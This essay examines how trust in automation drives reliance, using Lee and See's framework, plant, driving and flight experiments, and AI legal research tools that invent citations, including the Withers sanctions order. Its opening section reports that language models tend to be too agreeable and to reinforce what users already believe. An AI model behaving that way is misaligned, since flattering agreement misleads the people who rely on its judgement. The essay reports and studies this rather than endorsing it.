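The reply is weaker for a trained model. Its developers choose the training data and the kinds of answer that training rewards, but they don't write the rules that produce a particular answer, so the model can develop tendencies that nobody wanted. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues report that language models tend to be too agreeable and to reinforce what users already believe. A vendor of legal software presumably wants its tool to point out when a lawyer's theory of the case is bad. If the model supports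 a bad theory anyway, the lawyer would be wrong to infer from the vendor's intentions that the theory is sound.

A tool may also have several designers with different purposes. One company may train a model for general use, and another may adapt it for legal research. A general-purpose model is meant for so many tasks that its purpose rules out very few uses, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create an illusion that the model is competent at everything. The lawyer would learn more from a narrower statement, such as the vendor saying that it built the tool for contract motions in the other state and tested it on them. She would then know that the designers had her task in mind, though she would still need the test results to know whether they succeeded.

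## How trust turns into reliance, and how strongly

Whether the lawyer puts her research tool's draft into her motion depends on more than her trust in the tool. According to Lee and See, a person's intention to rely on a tool also depends on her confidence in her own ability, her workload, the risk she sees and the effort of using the tool. The lawyer is inclined to use the draft because she knows little of the other state's law and has a deadline, but the thought of a judge finding an invented case makes her more reluctant.

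People also use automation out of curiosity. Operators sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a controller behaves.

A person who intends to rely on automation may set it up incorrectly or be unable to use it, as when a driver has no time to type an address into a navigation system. Bad weather or poor maintenance can also make a system less capable when an operator decides to rely on it.

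### The feedback loop

What a person does with a tool affects what she learns about it, and so how much she trusts it next time. Her trust tends to rise if she uses the tool and it works, but is unlikely to grow if she never uses it, because she gets little information about what it can do. Someone who trusts a tool highly may watch it less and miss its occasional failures, so her trust can keep rising despite them.

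Small initial differences in trust can therefore become large. Suppose two operators start at the same plant, and one is slightly more willing to try the automatic pump controller. She turns it on, sees it work and comes to trust it. The other runs the pump by hand and learns nothing about the controller. After a month, they may have very different opinions of it. Lee and See think this loop could help explain why people vary so much in their trust, and why operators often settle on fully automatic or fully manual control.

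The feedback between trust and reliance is stronger for some tools than for others. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, distinguish automation that people can observe at any time from automation they can observe only while using it. An air traffic controller can see how a radar is working even when she ignores its information, but a plant operator has to let an automatic controller run the pump to find out how well it does so.

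A legal research tool is more like the radar, because a lawyer can run it alongside her own research and compare the results. This works well in her own state, where she has an answer to compare with. In the other state, she can't tell whether the tool's answer is right until she has done the research herself.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray studied this process in a simulated pasteurisation plant and published their main results in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each automatically or manually. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the 1992 experiment as ten training trials and fifty experimental trials over three days. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous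 Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one fault lasted a single trial and the other affected every trial on another day.

Trust rose a little while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after the faults. After a brief fault, it took several trials to recover. When a fault persisted, trust kept declining until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Trust did not recover fully when the automation improved. Lee and See suggest this was partly because operators who had switched to manual control couldn't see the improvement.

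The instructions may have strengthened the link between trust and performance. Participants were told that they would "assess the plant's performance" by rating its predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues note that this wording may have led participants to base their trust ratings on performance and disregard other causes of a bad result.

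In their 1994 paper, Lee and Moray compared operators' trust in the automation with their confidence in running the plant by hand. Operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and automatic control when the reverse was true. A time-series model, which predicts each trial partly from earlier trials, accounted for 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in operators' reliance.

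This strong result reflects more than trust. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), John Lee attributes almost the same range, 60.9 to 86.5 per cent, to trust and self-confidence combined with individual biases. Gao and Lee add that the model used the operator's previous use of automatic control. If an operator leaves a pump on automatic all day, her last trial predicts her next one very well, whatever she thinks of the pump. Some of the 60 to 86 per cent must therefore come from habit and standing preferences, but the published range doesn't show how much.

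The thesis repeats the experiment with different faults, and the model again described how operators used the automation. The individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

### The inertia of trust

Lee and See describe trust as having inertia, because it takes time to respond to a change in the automation. They report that a first-order differential equation can describe this. The simplest version is

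τ · dT/dt = C − T

*T* is the user's trust and *C* is the tool's capability, both on a scale from 0 to 100. *t* is time, which we can count in uses of the tool, and *dT/dt* is how fast trust is changing. The time constant *τ* (tau) determines how slowly trust responds. When trust is higher than capability, *C − T* is negative and trust falls, fastest at first, when the gap is widest.

If trust starts at *T₀* and capability stays the same, the solution is

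T = C + (T₀ − C) · e^(−t/τ)

After one time constant, about 37 per cent of the original gap remains. Suppose the lawyer's trust is 80, the tool's capability on her new task is only 40, and her time constant is five uses. After five uses, the 40-point gap has shrunk to about 15 points, so her trust is about 55. After ten uses, it is about 45. A user with a shorter time constant has trust with higher temporal specificity and would spend less time overtrusting the tool.

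The five uses are only an illustration, and trust can move faster. In Gao and Lee's version, trust after each step is a weighted average of the previous trust and the operator's current belief about the automation's capability. They gave the two equal weight, based on an earlier study of a similar task. If the lawyer's belief immediately dropped to 40, her trust would fall from 80 to 60 after one step, 50 after two, and about 41 after five.

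But her belief has to change first. The simple equation assumes that she can see what the tool is capable of. In Gao and Lee's model, when an operator gets no information about capability, her belief drifts back towards its starting level. The lawyer's trust therefore depends on how often she learns whether the tool was right. If she never finds out about its mistakes in the other state, she could use it fifty times and still trust it at 80.

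Trust also falls more after an automated aid's wrong recommendation than it rises after a correct one, a difference the simple equation leaves out. In Yang and colleagues' *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people took a memory test in which they had to pick out pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, while wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

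How much trust changed depended on what happened to the participant. Among people whose first choice was right, a wrong recommendation lowered trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they ignored it. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led participants to correct a wrong choice, but only 1.2 when they had already been right. A lawyer who catches an invented case before filing may likewise lose less trust in her tool than one who learns about it from the judge, although the tool made the same mistake.

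A single curve also hides large differences between people. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes earlier work in which the average person's trust stabilized with repeated use, roughly as a first-order equation predicts. But *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes some people who update their trust steadily on the evidence, some whose trust swings dramatically, and some who hardly trust the automation at all. Some newer models, such as the one in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), define a separate rule for each person.

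### Whether people watch trusted automation less

Part of the feedback loop depends on people paying less attention to automation they trust. Lee and See cite an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) in which people who monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks were poor at noticing its failures. In an earlier study by Thackray and Touchstone, people whose only task was to monitor the automation noticed almost every failure.

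The poor results could have come from inexperienced participants or an unrealistically high failure rate. Parasuraman and two colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with highly experienced pilots in 1994, and Molloy and Parasuraman repeated it with infrequent faults in 1996. Both got the same results. In another flight simulation, people detected later failures substantially better after doing the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes.

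People with other work to do often miss automation failures, even when they are experts, but it is less clear that trust is the reason. Moray argued that an operator who looks less often at a system that seldom fails may be making the best use of her limited attention, even though she will miss some failures. She could follow that policy without any particular feeling about the machine.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high unexpectedly detected more of its failures than people who scored low (53.4 per cent compared with 18.7 per cent). Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

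Studies that measure both trust and attention give more direct evidence. In their simulated plant, Muir and Moray found that operators with more trust in the automation monitored it less. In one experiment in Lee's thesis, operators checked untrusted controllers more often. Patton's 2023 review, part of the dissertation cited earlier, gives an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, which would mean that trust accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in monitoring. The average comes from only three correlations in two studies, one with 35 people and one with six.

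*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found a similar pattern, in which people who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less. Trust in its process or purpose did not show this pattern. If the same is true of legal research, the 196 correct citations are more likely to make the lawyer careless than the vendor's good reputation is.

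### Why more trusting people may not rely more

Patton also collected 25 correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they relied on it, which she calls dependence. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, which means that trust accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance between people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also found a low average, and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

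This seems at first to conflict with the 60 to 86 per cent from the pasteurisation plant. But Patton's review also includes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, where the correlations across its 18 participants were between −0.17 and −0.23. If anything, the participants who trusted the automation more used it slightly less.

Both results can be true because they answer different questions. Patton's correlations compare one person with another. The time-series model follows each person from trial to trial. Suppose three operators rate their trust out of ten before and after a fault:

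| Operator | Trust before | Time on automatic before | Trust after | Time on automatic after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 70% | 6 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 90% | 4 | 60% |
| C | 5 | 70% | 2 | 40% |

After the fault, each operator's trust falls by three points, and their time on automatic control falls by 30 percentage points. But across operators, the correlation between trust and reliance is zero both before and after the fault. Operator A trusts the automation most but may be very good at running the plant by hand. Operator C trusts it least but may dislike manual work or give low ratings to everything.

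Past decisions can have the same effect. In Gao and Lee's model, an operator compares her trust with her self-confidence, but switches between automatic and manual control only when the difference passes a threshold. Say her self-confidence is 60 and her threshold is 15. She will keep using automatic control until her trust falls below 45, but if she is using manual control, she won't switch until her trust rises above 75. Two such operators who both trust the automation at 60 can therefore differ in whether they use it, depending on which control they were already using.

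The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in reliance in a pasteurisation experiment with 24 people. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings to fit the same data, which makes the result somewhat less impressive.

Correlations between trust and reliance across people can also be low because of the measurements. If everyone in an experiment uses the same tool, their trust may not vary much, and some of the variation will reflect how they use the rating scale. Several studies were also very small. The highest correlation in Patton's review, 0.71, and one of the negative ones, −0.16, come from two experiments by Muir and Moray with six people each.

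The word "guides" is therefore easier to defend if it refers to changes within a person. When an operator's trust in the automation falls, she tends to rely on it less, as long as she is free to choose. But a firm that surveyed its lawyers about their trust in an AI tool might not be able to use the answers to find the ones who rely on it too much. Parasuraman and Riley warned that people's use of automation is difficult to predict because individuals differ widely and because trust, workload and risk interact.

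Even the evidence about changes within a person doesn't prove that trust causes reliance. When a pump fails, the operator trusts it less, but the failure itself might lead her to take over by hand whether or not her trust changed. Patton cites several studies in which trust statistically explained part of the link between reliability and reliance. This is what Lee and See would expect, but a third factor could still affect both trust and reliance.

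Better evidence would come from changing people's trust without changing what the tool does. The experiment on gossip about false alarms came close, but people's response times may have changed only because they expected a different rate of false alarms.

### Self-confidence and difficult tasks

Patton's dissertation also reports three experiments on when people choose to turn automation on. In the first, 150 students dispatched trucks as they filled up while matching package codes. An aid signalled when a truck was ready, and it was right 86 per cent of the time. After trying the task with and without the aid, the students chose whether to have it for the next block of trials, once with easy package codes and once with difficult ones.

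Students who never chose the aid trusted it less than the others, but the difference between trust and self-confidence separated the groups more clearly than trust alone. Those who never used the aid had far more confidence in themselves than trust in it, and those who used it both times had the smallest difference. The students gave these ratings after making their choice, so using the aid may have affected how much they trusted it.

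Students were no more likely to choose the aid when the codes were difficult. They performed worse and rated their workload higher, but their confidence in dispatching trucks without help hardly changed. Patton suggests that they may not have realised they needed help.

In the second experiment, 50 people tried to find a hostile ship among 5, 10, 15 or 20 ships on a screen. An automated aid highlighted suspicious ships and raised their accuracy from 26 to 43 per cent. Difficulty had no clear effect on use of the aid across the four levels, but people used it more with 20 ships (63 per cent) than with 5 (52 per cent). Use correlated with trust at 0.25 and with the difference between trust and self-confidence at 0.27, though both correlations narrowly missed statistical significance. People who did badly without the aid were no more likely to turn it on than those who did well.

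The third experiment used the same task with 2, 15 or 28 ships. Patton wanted to make 15 ships seem harder to some participants by showing them 2 ships first, and easier to others by showing them 28. This failed, because both groups found 15 ships about equally difficult. But the number of ships itself now had a large effect on use of the aid. Among the 86 people analysed, use rose from 45 per cent with 2 ships to 78 per cent with 15 and 83 per cent with 28.

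Average trust stayed between 3.2 and 3.5, while average self-confidence fell from 3.3 with 2 ships to 2.2 with 28. Self-confidence also correlated more strongly with use (−0.28) than trust did (0.12). The difference between the two had a slightly stronger correlation (0.32), but it explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in use. When Patton included the number of ships in a statistical model, self-confidence still predicted use, but trust no longer did.

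People can therefore come to rely on a tool more without trusting it more, because they trust themselves less. A study of drivers in familiar and unfamiliar cities also suggests this. But researchers haven't settled whether trust or self-confidence matters more. Patton notes that in a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. The aid in that experiment was always present, and Patton thinks agreeing with such an aid may involve a different decision from turning one on.

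Self-confidence may also affect how carefully people think about an AI tool's output. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information), who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Higher confidence in the AI went with less critical thinking, while higher confidence in their own ability went with more.

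The survey relied on people's own accounts of how much they thought, and it can't show that confidence caused the difference. Someone may be confident in the AI because the task is easy, and an easy task needs less thought. But the pattern is worrying for the lawyer, who is confident in her tool and has little confidence in her own knowledge of the other state's law.

Low self-confidence can still be a good reason to rely on a tool. In Patton's second experiment, the aid highlighted the right ship 89 per cent of the time with 5 ships but only 62 per cent with 20, yet people used it more with 20. That could be sensible, since they also did much worse on their own with 20 ships. The lawyer's case is similar if the tool knows the other state's law less well than her own state's but still better than she does. She can judge fairly easily how much her own ability drops, but she has much less evidence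 about how much the tool's does.

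## What happens when trust is carried into unfamiliar situations

The lawyer has checked 200 of her tool's citations in her own state and none in the state where she must now file. She will probably trust the tool there too, at least at first. Lee and See draw on the psychologist Julian Rotter, who argued that people base their expectations of a particular situation on their experience of situations they see as similar. These general expectations matter most while a situation is ambiguous, and less once people have direct experience of it.

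### How trust moves from one task to another

The similarities a user notices may not be the ones that affect the tool's accuracy. To the lawyer, two motions to dismiss a contract claim look nearly the same because they share a structure and raise the same kinds of argument. But the tool's accuracy may depend on how many of each state's decisions are in the vendor's database, and on how much people have written about those decisions. She can't tell either of these from the draft. She could also make the opposite mistake and avoid the tool for a tax question because she finds tax law hard, even if the tool handles it well.

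People may also carry trust from one machine to another. Lee and See cite a 1996 study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Pilots and students differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that experience with other machines explains the difference.

Low functional specificity makes the error larger. Suppose the lawyer now checks ten citations from the other state and finds three wrong. If she bases her trust on the tool's overall record, she adds these to her earlier checks and gets seven errors in 210, or about 3 per cent, so the tool still looks excellent. If she calculates the rates separately, she gets 2 per cent in her own state and 30 per cent in the other. Ten citations are too few to measure the second rate precisely, but if it were 2 per cent, she would find three or more errors less than once in a thousand such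 samples.

A lawyer who learned nothing from one motion about how the tool would handle the next would also have a problem, because she would never collect enough evidence to judge it on any task. She has to generalise, but it is hard to know which differences between tasks affect the tool's performance.

### Drivers in a city they didn't know

People might be more cautious about a device in a place they don't know. B. H. Kantowitz and two colleagues tested drivers in familiar and unfamiliar places and reported the results in the Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998). Their 48 participants, who all knew Seattle, drove simulated routes there and in an invented place called New City. The two road networks had the same layout, but the researchers rotated New City's map and used video of streets from around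 northwest Washington.

A device reported how heavy the traffic was on each stretch of road. Each driver made four trips, two in each of two cities, and each trip had seven stretches. All the reports were accurate on the first two trips. On the last two, the device was wrong about two of the seven stretches for some drivers and four for the others. Drivers began each trip with a possible bonus of $15 and lost part of it whenever they chose a slow road or met heavy traffic.

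The drivers trusted the device about equally in both cities, but they were less confident in themselves in New City (71.7 out of 100, compared with 76.6 in Seattle), so their trust in the device was higher relative to their self-confidence. This helped them when the reports were accurate. They lost an average of $8.67 per trip in New City, compared with $10.34 in Seattle, although they asked for about the same amount of information in both. The researchers suggest that in Seattle, drivers relied more on their own sense of the traffic and discounted the device's reports.

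Relying more on the device in New City was sensible because it was as accurate there as in Seattle. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a tool gets worse in a new place. It also doesn't prove that drivers carried their trust from one city to the other, since half of them started in New City. But it suggests that people don't become more wary of a device just because they don't know the area.

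The drivers also got quick feedback, which the lawyer won't get. They saw the real traffic soon after each report. Their trust fell when a report was wrong and recovered, though not always fully, when later reports were right.

### Pilots given a bad route

An experiment with airline pilots is closer to the lawyer's problem, because the computer's advice was good in some cases and bad in one that looked similar. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 experienced pilots to reroute an aircraft because of bad weather. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes on a map. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem.

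All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the second case, the computer's help was useful. A storm blocked the way, and favourable winds made it better to fly north of it. Four of the ten pilots who had only the sketching tool went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. All ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion went north.

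The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. The computer recommended an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. This was a poor choice because the storms could grow and merge, but the computer treated the forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose the eastern route, compared with three of those who could ask the computer and four of those who received its suggestion automatically.

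With ten pilots in each group, the difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the pilots' behaviour is more informative. Nine of the ten who received the automatic suggestion worked out both eastern and western routes in detail, so most of them did not accept it blindly. Several planned a western route, rejected it because they saw moderate turbulence near the end, and then returned to the computer's route without examining it as critically. Two of the pilots who chose the eastern route, one of whom had sketched it himself, said afterwards that the western one was better.

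Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow explanation. In the first case, pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in on a point near a storm and decide where to turn. Six of the ten gave the storm more room than the computer did. In each of the other groups, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, often after looking only at the national map. These pilots had the same weather data, but their task didn't require them to look closely at that point.

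The researchers didn't measure trust, so we can't tell whether good advice in the first two cases made the pilots more willing to accept bad advice in the third. But the cases show that a user may get little warning before the advice turns bad. All three involved thunderstorms in the aircraft's path, and only the third depended heavily on something the computer could not reason about. The pilots knew from experience that forecasts can be wrong, but the lawyer may not know enough about the other state's law to have a similar doubt.

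### What people expect of language models

Language models make it harder for users to generalise from one task to another, because the models' strengths don't follow the human pattern. A person who can solve a difficult calculus problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but a model may solve the calculus problem and still get the arithmetic wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise across 79 kinds of task. In each example, a person saw whether one question was answered correctly and predicted whether another would be. People generalised in consistent ways that the researchers could predict, but the models did not always perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the questions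 people chose to give it.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A weak model gets five of ten questions right, all of them easy. Its user sees it fail at hard questions, gives it only the easy ones, and gets five right answers out of five. A stronger model gets eight of the ten right, including all the hard ones, but misses two easy ones. Its user sees it succeed at hard questions and gives it all ten. She gets more right answers, but also two wrong ones she had no reason to expect.

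Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured the harm from such mistakes in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants who used it finished 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced work graders rated about 40 per cent better.

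The researchers designed another task to be beyond the model. Consultants had to advise a company's chief executive using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The figures seemed sufficient on their own, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. About 84 per cent of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it. Graders still tended to rate the AI users' written recommendations more highly. The experiment shows that skilled people can do worse with a tool than without it when they don't notice that a task is beyond it. It doesn't show that success at the first kind of task caused mistakes at the second, because different consultants did each kind.

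Both studies used models from GPT-4's generation or earlier. Today's models are far more capable, and one of them might well solve the case that misled the consultants. Greater capability reduces the number of mistakes, but it doesn't help users locate the remaining ones, and it leaves them fewer failures to learn from. Users' experience can also go out of date. Williams notes in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that a model's performance is often unstable even under the same name, and describes a 2026 study of legal citations by Liu and colleagues in which newer models did not consistently invent less than older ones.

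### Why unfamiliar law is a hard case

When the lawyer works with another state's law, she gets worse at spotting the tool's mistakes, and it may make more of them. The number of errors that reach the court is the number in the draft multiplied by the share she misses, so the two changes compound.

Suppose a lawyer uses a tool to draft a filing that makes 100 statements about the law. In her own state, four are wrong and she notices three, which leaves one. In another state, twelve are wrong and she notices only a quarter of them, which leaves nine. These figures are invented, but they show how three times as many mistakes in the draft can become nine times as many in the filing. Even if the tool were equally accurate in both states, she would miss three of the four mistakes in the other state because she notices only a quarter of them there.

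Early research gave some reason to expect accuracy to fall too. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models questions about federal court cases. Williams reports that 58 to 82 per cent of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. Wrong answers were most likely for cases from lower courts and less prominent jurisdictions, perhaps because people write less about those decisions and the models had less text to learn from.

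These numbers are out of date because the models were much weaker than today's and had no database of cases to search. The study also compared federal courts, so it doesn't directly show how accuracy differs from one state's law to another's. It is unclear how much a modern research tool's accuracy varies between states. Williams reviewed the research up to the middle of 2026 and found only a few studies of particular tools on particular tasks. He notes that the best-known test of commercial research tools did not separate its results by jurisdiction.

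Williams gives an example much like the lawyer's, in which someone drafts filings in state Y with a tool adapted to the law of state X. He points out that the tasks in the two states may differ in ways the user can't see. The user also can't look up how well the tool performs in state Y, because nobody seems to have published that figure.

Lebovits (2026), a New York judge, describes what this can look like in court papers. *AI and the Courts* lists "jurisdictional slippage" among several warning signs of careless AI use. Lebovits means ignoring binding decisions of the state's Appellate Division, or treating a federal or out-of-state standard of review as New York law. He doesn't say how often this happens. Williams goes further when he cites Lebovits as having identified it as a major problem.

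This kind of error is especially hard for a lawyer from another state to catch. A draft can cite only real cases, describe them correctly and still apply the wrong state's standard. A New York lawyer would probably recognise the mistake because she uses the right standard every month. A lawyer from elsewhere might find the wrong standard reassuring if it is the one used in her own state.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

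In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer used a research tool for a state it wasn't designed to cover. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026) describes how lawyers on both sides filed papers that cited nonexistent cases. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. Each side had a lead lawyer from out of state and a local lawyer who also signed the filings.

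The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm. She generally practised in Texas, Louisiana and Florida, and this was the only Mississippi case she had ever had. Her firm had bought a research tool, which the order doesn't name, from a Houston designer it had met through a legal education course. The firm had been using the tool for only ninety days when the court raised the problem. According to the lawyer, the designer had built it to find law from the places where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi.

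She used the tool anyway. Two of the city's filings cited four cases that the federal court could not find, including three supposedly decided by that same court. The firm's policy, adopted in 2025, required its lawyers to verify the tool's output independently, and most of the legal education courses she took that year had covered AI. She admitted that she had not verified the citations.

At the hearing in January 2026, the judge asked the lawyer why she had relied on a tool that wasn't designed for Mississippi. She said that it was supposed to give regional results and that Mississippi was in her firm's region. The court did not believe her and found that she had known about the tool's limits and had acted in bad faith. She also pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were invented. The court gave her no credit for this, agreeing with another judge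 who had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck".

Withers's lead lawyer, who practised alone in Louisiana, had used a different program, First Drafts. Her filing cited two cases that did not exist, and she hadn't checked them either. She said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but the court didn't believe her either. Neither local lawyer knew that AI was involved, and neither checked the filings. The city's local lawyer hadn't seen his side's filings before they went to the court.

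The court issued its sanctions on 8 June 2026:

| Lawyer | Fine | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| City's lead lawyer | $3,500 | Removed from the case and barred from appearing in that court for two years |
| Withers's lead lawyer | $2,500 | The same, and ordered to take a course on AI and legal ethics |
| Each local lawyer | $1,000 | Disqualified from the case |

It also referred all four to the authorities that discipline lawyers. The court had already cancelled the March trial, and the clients on both sides now had sixty days to find new lawyers. Withers would lose his case without further notice if he neither found a lawyer nor told the court he would represent himself.

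The Texas lawyer's conduct is not a clear example of trust carried too far. She used a tool meant for familiar states in a new one, which looks like low functional specificity, but the order doesn't describe how the tool had performed in Texas or how much she trusted it. She may have relied on it because she was short of time. And if the court was right that she knew the tool didn't cover Mississippi, she disregarded the most important piece of information about its purpose rather than being misled by a false similarity.

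Unfamiliar law may not have caused the invented cases either. In March 2026, two months after the hearing, Withers's lead lawyer filed two documents in a bankruptcy court in her home state of Louisiana. They also contained non-existent cases and statutes from AI output that she hadn't verified. This suggests that the main problem was failing to check, which can do harm even when lawyers work in their home state.

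Williams uses *Withers* to argue that a policy of telling lawyers to verify is inadequate unless it specifies how much verification the tool and task require. This is a fair criticism of many policies, but *Withers* is a poor example because the Texas lawyer did no checking, and looking up four citations would have revealed the problem.

The case shows how easily a safeguard against unfamiliarity can fail. Mississippi's federal courts require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a local one, who remains responsible for the case. Each side therefore had a lawyer with local knowledge who might have noticed that an invented Mississippi case looked odd, but only if that lawyer read the filing.

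### Goldman's novice

The lawyer could ask a second AI tool to check the first. But if the tools name different leading cases, she has to decide which to believe in an area of law she doesn't know. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge the subject herself, and he listed five kinds of evidence she might use.

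The first is the experts' arguments. A novice may not be able to tell whether an expert's premises are true, but Goldman thought the novice could learn something from how well each expert answers the other's objections. Skill in debate may be a sign of knowledge in people, although he recognised that it can also be a matter of style. It is a weaker sign in language models, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection.

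The second is whether other experts agree. Goldman warned that the number of experts who agree means little if they aren't independent. A hundred followers who repeat whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's own word. Suppose each of two research tools names the wrong leading case 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 4 per cent of the time. If they use the same model and database, both could be wrong almost 20 per cent of the time, and they would often name the same wrong case. The lawyer may not know which model either vendor uses.

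The third is how qualified people judge the experts, including through degrees, licences and other credentials. A licence to practise in the other state is evidence that a lawyer has studied its law. An AI tool has no equivalent, and Williams's review suggests that no independent test of either tool on that state's law is available.

The fourth is evidence of interests and biases. Both vendors want to sell their products, so that interest won't help her choose between their tools. She could test whether a tool tends to agree with its user by asking the question twice, worded once to favour her client and once to favour the other side. If the leading case changes with the wording, she has reason to doubt both answers. If it stays the same, she has learned little, because a tool can be consistently wrong.

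The fifth is the experts' track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use a record without understanding how an expert reached her conclusions. Someone who knows no astronomy can't evaluate the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the predicted day. The lawyer's record of how well her tool performs comes from her own state. The court's ruling may eventually show her whether the tool named the right leading case in the other state, but she will have filed the motion by then.

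The move to another state therefore affects the best of Goldman's five kinds of evidence the most. She might do better to consult a local lawyer, who has a licence there and perhaps a record in similar cases, can explain which decisions judges actually follow, and may be able to say when she doesn't know. But this costs money, and as *Withers* shows, it only helps if the local lawyer reads the draft.

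Goldman's problem is also harder than the lawyer's in one respect, because his novice can't evaluate the experts' evidence directly. The lawyer doesn't know the other state's law, but she has spent fifteen years reading cases, telling holdings from passing remarks, and checking whether a later court has overruled a decision. If a tool cites a case, she can open it and see what the court decided.

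## Checking the output instead of trusting the tool

When the lawyer reads a cited case, she can judge that part of the draft without trusting the tool. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argued in July 2026 that "verification substitutes for trust" because a lawyer, unlike an airline pilot, can examine the output before she relies on it.

If he is right, part of Lee and See's reasoning doesn't apply to her. They argue that trust guides reliance partly because users can't catch a machine's mistakes in time. A lawyer who can catch them has less need of trust. Pilots and lawyers don't always differ in this way, since the pilots in the rerouting experiment had time to compare routes, and a lawyer whose motion is due tonight may have very little. But most drafts leave some time for checking.

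The check has to use a source independent of the tool. The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted their position every hour from the same GPS receiver they were supposed to be checking. A lawyer who asks her research tool whether a citation it gave her is real is doing much the same thing.

How far checking can replace trust depends on the kind of error. The lawyer can compare an error of commission with an outside record because it appears in the draft, but an error of omission leaves nothing there to compare.

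### Five checks on a draft

The easiest check is whether a cited case exists. The lawyer types the citation into a database and sees whether a case comes up with the same name. This takes a minute or two and almost no legal knowledge. The name matters because AI sometimes attaches an invented or unrelated name to a real volume and page number.

A failed search in a free database doesn't prove that a case is fake. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) collected 27,949 citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener, a large free database, had no match for about a tenth of them, mostly because those citations used numbers from the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. Someone without a subscription may have to pay up to $100 for a single commercial search.

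Next, the lawyer can check whether each quotation is exact by searching the cited opinion for the words. This also takes minutes and needs no knowledge of the other state's law. She only has to search the case that her draft cites, which is much easier than showing that a quotation appears nowhere. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025), for example, looked for the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery", which a litigant had attributed to a real decision. The judge could not find it in that decision or in any other, in Delaware or elsewhere.

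Checking whether the case supports the point takes longer because she has to read it, which might take half an hour for a long opinion. Her experience reading cases helps, but she could still miss that a familiar term has a special meaning in the other state.

In January 2026, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that he had revised with generative AI without verifying the citations. The brief contained invented citations, quotations and statements of law. According to the judge's order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), he admitted what he had done the day after the other side pointed out the problem. That same day, he filed a corrected brief that kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them.

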